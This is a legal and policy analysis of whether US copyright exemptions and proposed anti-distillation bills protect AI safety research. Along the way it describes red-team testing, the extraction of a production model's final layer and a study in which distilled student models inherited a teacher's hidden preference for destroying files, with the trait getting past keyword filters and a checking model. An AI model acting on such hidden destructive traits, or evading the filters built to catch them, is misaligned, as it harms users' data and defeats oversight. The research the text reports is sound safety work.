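The Register of Copyrights refused to recommend an exemption for AI bias research because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms. To recommend an exemption, she has to find that the ban on circumvention itself is more likely than not to hurt people who want to use a work lawfully. An exemption from copyright law will not reopen a researcher's account after a company closes it or raise the company's limit on queries. Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Library of Congress accepted the Register's recommendation.

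Suzanne Wilson, a senior lawyer at the U.S. Copyright Office, said that the Office had reviewed each alleged harm and concluded that an exemption would not cure them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes her as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". She suggested that Congress or other agencies might want to act. The Office also wrote that its refusals were not judgments on the merits of the activity, and that petitioners could try again with more evidence.

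The Register's refusal is therefore weak evidence for either side in the argument about abuse, because it did not depend on whether a competitor could pose as a trustworthiness researcher. If a legislature passed a wider ban on extracting capabilities, the ban would create the harm that the Register could not attribute to section 1201. Researchers would then have a much stronger case for an exemption, and it would be harder to avoid the question of who else might use it.

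### The 2027 cycle

The U.S. Copyright Office began the next round on 9 June 2026. To renew an existing exemption, a petitioner only has to sign a declaration that the need continues and add an explanation, for which the Office expects one or two paragraphs to be enough. Opponents must provide evidence, not speculation, of new legal or factual developments that make the old record unreliable. The Office told them not to comment on whether a particular user's activities comply with the exemption.

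If a developer discovered that a competitor had used the security-research exemption to decrypt a model and copy it, the developer could sue, but the breach alone would not be grounds for opposing the exemption's renewal. The developer would have to show something more general, such as that new business models had changed the market for the software. Renewal is therefore a poor way to monitor abuse, and three years without objections would not prove that nobody had misused an exemption.

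Opponents sometimes succeed. In a notice published on 28 October 2026, the Office proposed to renew every existing exemption for which it had a petition except the one for repairing medical devices. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, reports that the trade association AdvaMed had filed sworn declarations from device executives, who said that manufacturers sell and license servicing software separately from the software that runs the device. The Office found that this new evidence might make its old record unreliable, so the medical-device exemption must now go through a full proceeding. An AI developer that could document a similar market for its protected software might try the same approach in a later round.

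The security-research exemption is not subject to any such proceeding. According to Gayed, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to renew it. Under the timetable in the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the renewed exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

It is less clear whether anyone has renewed the attempt to cover AI. The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted the proposals into ten classes, including medical device repair. Gayed describes six of them: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, two classes for video games, and repair. None of these concerns AI research, but one of the other four could, since the Office's page on the proceeding names only the repair class. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. The deadline for petitions passed in August, so if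 AI research is not among the ten classes, its supporters will probably have to wait for the next round.

The notice did address AI under another exemption, for text and data mining, which lets scholars analyse large collections of books or films by computer. When the Association of American Publishers raised AI training, Gayed reports, the Office replied that researchers may break digital locks under this exemption to compile training data for AI models. The exemption covers books and films rather than the answers of a commercial model, but its conditions are an interesting alternative to those for security research.

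The text and data mining exemption restricts who can copy works and for what purpose. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) describes the eligible users as researchers affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education, or students and staff working at their direction, and the purpose as scholarly research and teaching. The exemption also has provisions on securing the collection and on when researchers may view the works in it, both of which the Librarian of Congress revised in 2024. The security-research exemption has no comparable provisions.

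An affiliation is much easier to check than a purpose. A similar condition on research that uses models' answers would exclude Alibaba's staff, who published a distillation study under the company's name, but it might still admit the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that used OpenAI's answers to improve an Alibaba model. It would also exclude the independent testers and small security firms that the current exemption allows to work, and they do much of the testing that an exemption is supposed to protect.

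### The conditions and who must prove them

Supporters of a temporary exemption must first show the Register, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it is needed. In a later US civil suit, a defendant who relies on an exemption must usually prove that it applies, so a researcher accused of circumvention would have to produce evidence of good faith. In a criminal case under section 1201, the government must prove that the defendant acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. That is easier to prove against a company building a product than against most academics.

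The table gives the apparent aim of each condition, judged from its wording, and the burden in a civil suit unless it indicates otherwise.

| Condition | Where it applies | What it was written to prevent | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully obtained copy or device | Encryption research; temporary exemption, for the researcher's own device | Work on pirated copies or stolen devices | Researcher |
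| Effort to get permission | Encryption research | Breaking a lock without giving the owner a chance to agree | Researcher |
| Authorisation from the owner or operator | Security testing; temporary exemption, for other people's systems | Intrusion presented as testing | Researcher |
| Purpose requirement | All three exemptions, in different words | Piracy or break-ins presented as research | Researcher |
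| Harm-avoidance requirement | Temporary exemption | Injury to users or the public during a test | Researcher |
| Limits on the use of findings | Security testing, as a factor; temporary exemption, as a requirement | Exploiting a flaw instead of helping to fix it | Researcher |
| No help to infringers | Encryption research and security testing, as a factor; temporary exemption, as a requirement | Spreading pirated works or ways to copy them | Researcher |
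| Training or experience | Encryption research, as a factor | Pirates posing as cryptographers | Researcher |
| Reporting findings to the copyright owner or developer | Encryption research and security testing, as a factor | Leaving a flaw unknown to those who could fix it | Researcher |
| Compliance with other laws | Encryption research; security testing; temporary exemption until 2021 | Using a copyright exemption to excuse hacking | Researcher |
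| Affiliation with a nonprofit university | Text and data mining | Commercial copying under a scholarly exemption | Researcher |
| Good-faith security research | Justice Department policy of 2022 | Prosecution of genuine testers | Nobody in court; prosecutors assess the evidence before charging |

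## How do current bills and proposals treat research?

The copyright exemptions each describe the research they protect, but the leading US bill against distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, has no research exemption. It lets a model's owner decide who may train on the model's answers, and foreigners who do so without permission could be publicly listed and sanctioned. Critics have variously proposed a legal safe harbour for researchers, conditional immunity, or no new restrictions on using a model's answers.

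### What counts as a model extraction attack

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Model Theft bill on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The attacker must also query the model in at least one of three ways:

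- by getting around the owner's technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- with fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- in breach of terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

A breach of terms is therefore enough by itself, even if the customer opened the account honestly and probably commits no offence under the CFAA.

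Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from all the circumstances, including:

- their volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing;
- their concentration on specific capabilities;
- the coordinated use of several accounts;
- a match between their timing and the development of another model.

The bill sets no standard of proof for this inference. A large safety evaluation could also show the first two signs.

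Under the bill, training a model is not an attack if it complies with the owner's terms, has the owner's express authorisation or falls "within a permitted exception". The word "research" appears only in the opening statement of principles, which calls authorised training that follows the owner's terms "a legitimate research method".

The definition covers only models owned by US persons who keep the weights secret and offer access through an API or a similar interface. It also covers only querying, so it excludes copying weight files from a server, even though the opening principles list weights among the things attackers acquire. This omission matters little because stealing the files is already illegal.

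### Where researchers stand under the bill

The definition of an attack excludes testers who don't train a model, so a safety institute that only scored a model's answers would not be committing one, even if it broke the terms of service. Other laws would still apply to the institute.

But "another AI model" can include models that don't compete with the original. A tester develops another model when training a small classifier to spot a commercial model's insecure code, as does a researcher who distils a model to find out whether its safeguards survive distillation.

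Whether such an experiment is an attack would often depend on the wording of the provider's terms. Suppose a university in Toronto trains a student model on a commercial model's answers to see whether the commercial model's refusals carry over. The experiment is an attack if the terms forbid training any model on those answers, but if they forbid only building competing products, the university has complied and the bill does not apply. The provider can change its terms, and therefore whether the experiment is an attack, by updating a web page.

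The bill doesn't define a "permitted exception" or give any agency the power to create one. The phrase may refer only to exceptions that the owner permits, which would add almost nothing to the owner's authorisation. A court or an agency could also read it to include exceptions in other laws. A future research exemption would then apply under the bill too, but current law would add little, because the section 1201 exemptions excuse breaking digital locks rather than training models.

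The penalties apply to "entities of concern". This term covers foreign persons and companies in China, Russia or other countries that the government designates, and those under the control of such companies. It also covers any foreign person who conducts or attempts an extraction attack. The Toronto researchers would therefore become entities of concern by running their experiment, even though Canada is not a country of concern.

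Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify attackers. It would then have to name those who had carried out attacks in the past year on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which it could keep online for up to five years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, and the President could freeze offenders' US assets. The sanctions have exceptions for humanitarian aid, intelligence work and some international obligations, but none for research.

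The bill contains no procedure for challenging a listing. The government cannot publish an owner's confidential information in the list without the owner's permission, so researchers could be listed without seeing the logs on which their listing was based.

Huizenga and Moolenaar's bill also targets foreign resellers who knowingly supply accounts to entities of concern. Its one public-interest exception covers services that only disguise a user's location so that people in countries of concern can speak freely online. A similar exception for researchers would have been easy to add.

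An entity of concern under the bill must be foreign, so an American company such as xAI could distil OpenAI's models without being covered. But the bill doesn't define "United States person", so it is unclear how it would treat a foreign doctoral student at an American university.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, the committee adopted a technical amendment that moved the State Department's tasks to the Commerce Department. In June Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). His amendment lets the Secretary of Commerce rather than the Secretary of State designate countries of concern, but it defines a model extraction attack exactly as the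 April text did, so the committee seems not to have changed how the bill treats research.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes several of its technology provisions, including a programme for reporting AI incidents at the Defense Department. The article does not mention Huizenga's amendment, but the House may still have adopted it. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to start had failed on 14 July.

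The Model Theft bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

### The White House, NIST and the states

The day after the committee's vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. Just Security quotes its main commitments: the administration will share information with American companies about foreign attempts at "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation", help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

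NSTM-4 forbids nothing, so researchers need no exemption from it. IAPS notes that NSTM-4 also recognises legitimate uses of distillation, including in the development of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NSTM-4's emphasis on industrial scale would leave out nearly all academic work. The Model Theft bill sets no minimum scale, so a project with 10,000 answers could count as an attack, as could one with 10 million.

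Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Their bill leaves it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have 180 days to begin talking to companies but no deadline for finishing the standards. The House science committee now has the bill.

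NIST must consult companies, including those that build, sell or deploy AI systems and those that supply substantial computing power, data or technical services for them. A commercial testing firm might qualify, but a university laboratory probably would not. The Model Theft bill is better here because it requires the government to consult academic experts on attack patterns and defence methods. If developers dominate the drafting at NIST, they have little reason to accommodate research they dislike. A researcher who met their definition would break no law, since the standards are voluntary, but companies could still use the definition to decide which accounts to close.

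The security-disclosure project disclose.io reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI models in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills came from seven states, and four were already law. None had a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses such a model. The bills regulate large developers, for example by making them publish safety plans and report incidents, and create no offence that a researcher would need an exemption from.

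The bills could still make research harder, because a developer with a legal duty to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request about security. disclose.io presents this as an inference and concedes that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

Connecticut's law comes closest to helping researchers. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation and that damages data or a system, so an authorised test is not a cyberattack. But *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that the definition does not stop a developer from treating the test as misuse. Similarly, the exclusion in the Model Theft bill would keep a researcher off the government's list, but the company could still close the researcher's account.

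New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities from developers' duties when they do academic AI research, but it has no comparable exemption for independent researchers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would override many state rules for AI developers and has no provision for security research.

### Leaving permission to the owner

Huizenga's approach has some advantages. An owner can ask who a researcher is and what the project involves before the model gives any answers, whereas a court has to reconstruct the purpose afterwards. Copying is still illegal if the copier gets permission by lying about their identity, because that counts as using misrepresented credentials. The owner can also withdraw permission as soon as the research turns into something else. OpenAI's agreement with Carlini and colleagues shows that this approach can work.

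The bill's supporters are mostly concerned with China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese companies get around US controls on AI chips by distilling American models instead of training their own, and that the bill would close this loophole. According to Just Security, the President's freedom to withhold sanctions gives the United States bargaining power.

That freedom would also give foreign academics some protection, since a President is unlikely to freeze a professor's assets over a conference paper. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's export controls and sanctions to affect very few additional people and organisations (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). But the government must include any attacker it identifies on the published Attackers List, and an academic could lose grants or collaborators through the listing alone.

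The main weakness is that companies can turn down their critics, as they can under the authorisation condition in section 1201(j). Some supporters also want tougher measures. If the government identifies an entity, IAPS wants Congress to treat it as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a House China committee report calls for the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial espionage. A foreign researcher who broke a company's terms could then be accused of industrial espionage.

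IAPS proposes barring federal agencies from using models built by entities of concern, except for research and national security. This research exemption would let government scientists study a Chinese model, but it would not cover outside researchers studying American models.

### A safe harbour in the statute

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it first. She objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and forbid much that poses little or no security risk. She would have Congress define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities, and add safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.

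A statutory safe harbour would give researchers a rule that companies could not rewrite. The Toronto university could plan a three-year project without worrying that new terms would reclassify it as an attack halfway through. Maldonado also expects political pressure to extend the law beyond its original targets, and a safe harbour in the original text would be harder to remove than one added later.

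Maldonado also worries that much of the evidence for the Attackers List would probably come from AI companies without independent checks, so she wants a public summary of the grounds for each listing. A summary would help a wrongly accused researcher even without a safe harbour.

In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado had earlier warned that such laws might inadvertently criminalise standard academic benchmarking. The Model Theft bill doesn't cover benchmarking, because benchmarking doesn't train a model. Her warning applies better to distillation experiments, or to a later law with a broader definition.

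The two changes Maldonado proposes overlap. If something had to involve account fraud to count as an attack, researchers who used their own names would not need a safe harbour. It would matter mostly to researchers who used false names, perhaps to check that a company was not giving known testers a better-behaved model. These researchers are also the hardest to tell from copiers, and she does not explain how a "legitimate" tester would prove they were not copying the model.

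### Immunity with conditions

*Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*, by Guan, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, proposes different rules for different uses of the student model. A company could clone a model and sell a direct substitute under contract or a compulsory licence, paying a royalty for about one to three years. A student model that added new functions or served a new field could be exempt from the royalty.

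Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* would give academic, auditing and safety work a broad exemption, provided that any deployment stayed non-commercial. Every immunity would depend on meeting transparency, privacy and safety obligations. One proposed duty is to disclose which teacher model a distilled model learned from before releasing the distilled model commercially.

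This has an advantage over a rule based on purpose, because outsiders can more easily see that a product is on sale than why someone sent a query. A firm that sold its student model would lose the research exemption even if it began with an honest experiment. A commercial copier would also have less reason to pose as a researcher, because it could pay for a licence instead.

The condition is harder to apply when a university gives its model away. Suppose the Shanghai team that improved Alibaba's Qwen with OpenAI's answers had put the new weights online for free. The team's own use would have been non-commercial, but Alibaba could have built the weights into a paid service. Guan would need a rule for later users as well as the researchers, and a duty to disclose would not be enough if later users ignored it.

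Guan's ban on "improper means" could also undo much of the exemption. It covers hacking, circumvention and "breach", even for a good purpose. Guan justifies the ban partly by the duty to keep promises, which suggests that "breach" includes breaking a contract. If so, a researcher who distilled a model against its terms would lose the exemption, which would again depend on the owner's permission.

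Guan allows for differences between countries. A version for economies that put creators and users first would include research rights that contracts cannot waive. Guan expects a US version to favour developers, with strict enforcement of terms of service and only a small exemption for research. That is close to what the Model Theft bill already provides.

The scheme would also do little about a hostile state. A compulsory licence makes sense when the harm is lost revenue, but royalties would not compensate the United States for a model that ended up in a foreign military system.

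### Policing access instead of outputs

Sokhansanj's proposal would avoid most of these problems because it creates no new right in a model's outputs. It would target false accounts and evasion of access limits, and make it easier for companies to warn one another about them. He accepts that sanctions may have a place in foreign policy but doubts that they would do much to stop distillation.

He also opposes defining distillation as trade secret theft, which IAPS in effect proposes for entities on the government's list. He believes a definition adopted for foreign cases would eventually spread into private lawsuits and broader legislation. American researchers and small developers could then face claims under a rule that Congress aimed at Chinese laboratories.

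Lambert takes a similar view in Interconnects. He would call what the Chinese labs are doing jailbreaking or abuse, so that distillation itself does not come to be seen as criminal. He fears that hasty rules will make it too risky for Western academics and smaller companies to use Chinese open-weight models, while the Chinese labs carry on as before. He estimates that it would take more than six months to build replacements that people adopted, and that many researchers would have moved to other work by then.

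A research label would be of little use under this approach because fraudulent access would be unlawful whatever its purpose. Training a model later would not make a customer's honest access unlawful, and nobody would have to prove the intent behind a query.

The drawback is that a domestic competitor could distil a rival's model under its own name and face only a contract claim. Companies could also keep closing the accounts of testers they dislike. Sokhansanj accepts that stronger measures might be justified if government research showed that distillation posed a meaningful safety risk. His position rests partly on how little anyone knows about that risk.

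### Five cases

The table applies the four approaches to the same conduct. The first results column follows the Model Theft bill as written, and the second adds Maldonado's changes.

| Conduct | Owner's permission | Statutory safe harbour | Immunity with conditions | No right in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Toronto university tests a model under its own name and trains nothing | Not an attack | Not an attack | No distillation to restrict | Lawful, though the company may close the account |
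| The university distils the model under its own name, against the terms, for research | Attack | Not an attack | Exempt, unless "breach" includes breaking the terms | No offence, but a possible contract claim |
| A US company distils it under its own name, against the terms, to build a rival | Outside the bill | Outside the bill | Royalty for a limited time, unless "breach" includes breaking the terms | Contract claim |
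| A Chinese lab distils it through thousands of false accounts | Attack | Attack | Banned | Action against the fraudulent access |
| The university loses its account and finishes its research through a false one | Attack | Depends on how Congress words the safe harbour | Banned | Possible CFAA liability |

A safe harbour in the Model Theft bill would not help domestic competitors, because the bill does not apply to them. If Congress limited the safe harbour to researchers who used their own names, it would not help the large Chinese campaigns either. The most likely abuser would be a foreign company with a genuine research arm, such as Alibaba.

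Congress could deal with that by withholding the safe harbour from entities based in China and the other countries of concern, a category already in the bill. This would preserve the Toronto university's protection but remove it from honest academics in Shanghai, although most of them probably have no lawful access to a model like Claude.

This solution would stop working if Congress extended the ban to Americans, or if courts began to treat distillation as trade secret theft in private suits. A company like xAI would then have a reason to claim the safe harbour, and could do so under its own name and from an American address. Congress would need another way to tell the company's research from its product development.

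## Can a purpose requirement separate safety testing from copying?

A purpose requirement makes the exemption depend on why someone queried the model. It works well when the tester has no product of their own and badly when an organisation does real safety research and also builds models, though much depends on how the requirement is worded.

"Solely for research" is the strictest version. Section 1201(j) uses it for security testing, and any second aim takes the tester outside the exemption. "Primarily for research" allows lesser aims, as the temporary copyright exemption does for the use of findings. A looser version excludes only people who are developing a competing model, so a novelist or an insurance company would qualify without doing any research. Developers' contracts already contain similar restrictions. Anthropic's terms, as The American Bazaar quotes them, bar customers from using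 Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

### Testing without training

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose an independent red team sends a commercial model 5,000 requests for things like drug recipes, counts how many the model answers and publishes the result. The team satisfies all three wordings. If it also trains a filter on the harmful answers and sells the filter, it might no longer satisfy "solely". A ban on developing a competing model still wouldn't apply to the team, unless the model's developer sold filters too.

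A red team that clearly isn't a competitor can still break other terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds, for example, that Anthropic's rule on deceptive techniques leaves psychologists unsure whether they may use Claude in a study that deceives its participants. An exemption with a purpose requirement would need to override such terms to help these researchers much.

The researchers who extracted the last layers of OpenAI models were also doing security research, but they were less independent. Nine of the fourteen authors worked for Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, and one worked for OpenAI. For about $200, they also worked out the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model. To protect the model's weights, they did not extract its last layer, and they left the width out of the paper at OpenAI's request. They published the widths of three older models, which OpenAI had retired.

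Google employees therefore knew a number that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. Carlini and colleagues note that people often attribute such secrecy to competition. The number was probably worth little, since the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences even from learning a whole layer, and nothing suggests that Google used it. But a Google product team could have run the same attack to learn about a rival, and only the purpose would have differed.

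The study satisfies all three wordings, though "solely" requires some trust in the authors' employer. OpenAI did not need that trust because it had approved the work, and it later confirmed the results and negotiated what the paper would reveal. The researchers chose their five targets because they could get advance permission only for those production models.

### Safety research that needs a student

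Researchers can answer some safety questions only by training a student model. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from its teacher through seemingly unrelated data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove any sequence that hints at owls, then train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy may come to prefer owls as well.

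Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tried this with a more dangerous trait. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher produced 400 examples of harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every example that contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "purge", which left between 64 and 245 examples, depending on the run. Students trained on these chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

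The effect ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs, and part of it came from distillation in general. When the students could investigate before acting, that general part disappeared but the trait remained, and 33.9% of episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, against 6.4% for the untrained model. Neither keyword filters nor a second model that checked the examples prevented the transfer. A researcher allowed only to read the teacher's answers would probably have missed the danger.

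Dang and colleagues used open-weight models, so they needed no exemption from a rule that protects closed ones. Much of this research can also be done with open-weight models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same model. Outsiders cannot get a copy of Claude to train, so with Claude as the teacher they could study only the weaker transfer. But companies do train their own models on the answers of closed ones, so some of the research has to use closed models as teachers too.

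*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports such an experiment with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. The researchers wanted to make smaller models better at refusing jailbreak prompts in several languages, but the models became less safe and scored lower on a mathematics test. Nobody would sell these models as rivals to o1-mini, but the researchers could not have known that when they collected its answers. Anyone applying a purpose requirement has to judge them on what they intended at the time.

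These experiments count as research under "solely" and "primarily". But if a "competing model" is any model that can do the same tasks as the teacher, even a student that never leaves the laboratory is one, and the loosest of the three wordings restricts safety research the most. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the term to models that someone sells or releases.

The purpose is less clear when the student is supposed to be useful. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transfers the safety of one small model to others while trying to preserve their abilities. In two Llama students, harmful prompts succeeded about 12% of the time after further training, the lowest rate among the student-training methods the paper compared. If a company did this to its own chatbot, the same training run would be both safety research and product improvement. It would fail a "solely" requirement, probably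 pass a "primarily" one, and fail the competing-model wording if the chatbot competed with the teacher.

### When a rival runs the tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that each company temporarily gave the other access with relaxed safety filters. Anthropic said that companies often publish such work late or not at all, and that this creates blind spots.

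Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of their joint tests in late August, but by then they were in a separate dispute. News broke on 1 August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API because OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, a programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". An OpenAI spokesperson said the access had been for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports both positions. According to Techzine, both companies described the dispute as unrelated to the joint tests.

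The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies therefore agreed that a competitor may test Claude's safety, but disagreed about whether OpenAI had gone beyond such testing.

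This is hard to settle. For example, OpenAI could use Claude's answers to the prompts about self-harm both to learn whether Claude was safe and to find where GPT-5 needed work before its launch. In its August post, OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-5 had improved substantially in areas such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The joint tests may not have contributed to that improvement. But a lab that tests a competitor for sycophancy will usually learn something about its own model too, and it would be strange to ask the lab to ignore it.

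"Solely" would therefore exclude most safety testing by competitors, which would be a real loss because they have the staff and computing power to do it well. "Primarily" would cover the joint tests, but whether it covered OpenAI's comparisons before the launch would be open to argument. Under the competing-model wording, the answer depends on whether comparing two models counts as developing one of them. A legislature could restrict that wording to training, which would give OpenAI a good defence because the reported complaint was about internal testing and the use of a coding tool.

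### An institute that evaluates and builds

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory both publishes safety evaluations and builds large models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses AI models in seven areas of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the manipulation of people. In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with a trillion parameters, or weights. The Shanghai Municipal Government publicised the release in *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). This publicity shows official interest in the laboratory but not who funds or directs it.

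Some of its researchers also study distillation. Liu and colleagues, from the laboratory and Shanghai universities, propose a way to keep a student model from picking up its teacher's hidden traits. In one test, the method cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. It could make distilled models safer, but it could also help someone copy a teacher's skills without its faults. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models. Anthropic does not accuse the laboratory of copying Claude in either of its reports on distillation.

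Suppose the laboratory asked to run its seven-area evaluation on Claude. The evaluation team could honestly say that its project was solely research. A year later, another team at the laboratory could train the next Intern model on Claude's answers. All three wordings would allow the evaluation because they cover only the purpose of the project itself, and the laboratory has many other projects.

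A legislature could instead test the purpose of the whole institution. The Shanghai laboratory would then fail a "solely" requirement, but so would Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, which also build models. None of the wordings addresses whether a government could demand the data, which matters most to people who worry about a foreign military. Refusing every Chinese institute would also have a drawback, because the science of measuring these risks is immature everywhere and a growing number of Chinese organisations do safety evaluations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

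| Conduct | Solely for research | Primarily for research | Not for developing a competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent red team collects harmful answers and publishes the failure rate | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Security researchers recover part of a production model's weights, as Carlini and colleagues did | Allowed, if their employer makes no use of the results | Allowed | Allowed, on the same condition |
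| Safety researchers train a student to see which traits it inherits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if "competing" leaves out models that nobody sells or releases |
| A rival laboratory tests a competitor's model | Excluded if the results also guide its own model | Joint tests allowed; comparisons before a launch uncertain | Depends on whether comparison counts as development |
| An institute that also builds models runs a safety evaluation | Allowed when the project starts | Allowed when the project starts | Allowed when the project starts |

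### What happened with computer chips

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. A chip's layout, the arrangement of its transistors and wiring, could be expensive to design but cheap to copy. The Act gave designers exclusive rights in their layouts. But engineers routinely took competitors' chips apart to learn from them, and the industry considered this fair. The Act therefore lets people reproduce a layout "solely for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating" it. They may then use what they learn in a chip of their own, as long as its layout is original.

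At the hearings, witnesses and legislators worried about how to tell this kind of study from piracy. A senior vice president of Intel suggested looking at the suspected company's records. A company that had really studied a chip would have diagrams, trial layouts, simulations and thousands of hours of work to show, which a pirate would lack because it skips that work.

The Federal Circuit's *Brooktree Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc.* (1992) tested that idea. Brooktree had designed a successful chip for colour video displays, and in 1986 its competitor AMD opened one up and photographed it. Most of the chip consisted of one small memory cell, repeated more than 6,000 times. AMD's designer thought the cell had eight transistors, when it had ten, and spent about six months trying and failing to design a working cell with eight. Early in 1987, with his supervisors pressing him to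 finish, he looked at Brooktree's chip again, and within a week he had a solution that used ten transistors in Brooktree's arrangement. He testified that a job candidate had given him the idea, but another AMD witness said the candidate was dead.

AMD's records of two and a half years of work that cost more than $3 million were evidence of independent effort, but they did not prove that the result was original. The trial judge told the jury to place "great weight" on such records, but the jury still found that AMD had infringed. The appeals court upheld the verdict, saying a reasonable jury could have concluded that AMD's records of work on the cell documented only its failures, and that AMD copied the design as soon as it understood the chip correctly.

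For AI researchers too, it matters when a record was made and which decision it covers. AMD's history showed a long period of real study followed by a sudden change, and the jury could compare the dates. A laboratory accused of copying a model could similarly produce a dated test plan, a list of the people who had access to the answers, and the training records of its own products. The training records would matter most, because even extensive records of the safety evaluation wouldn't show what a product team did afterwards.

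AMD was openly designing a product, which the Act allowed, so the dispute was about whether the product was original, and the word "solely" did not decide the case. The jurors could judge originality by looking at the cells. Brooktree's expert showed them a video that laid one cell over the other, and it was played four times, including once in the jury room.

AI models have nothing comparable that could be placed side by side to detect distillation. A student model can differ from its teacher in size and architecture, and its weights will not match the teacher's in any case. Its answers may resemble the teacher's because it was distilled from the teacher, or because both models trained on the same public text, which now includes many AI answers posted online. Effort is also poor evidence of innocence, because a serious distiller writes prompts, filters data, runs failed experiments and keeps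 records, just as a safety researcher does.

The Act also encourages a rival to study a chip and build a better one with the same function. Model developers want to stop this kind of competition, but the same rule, applied to AI, might excuse a company that distilled Claude and then added substantial abilities of its own.

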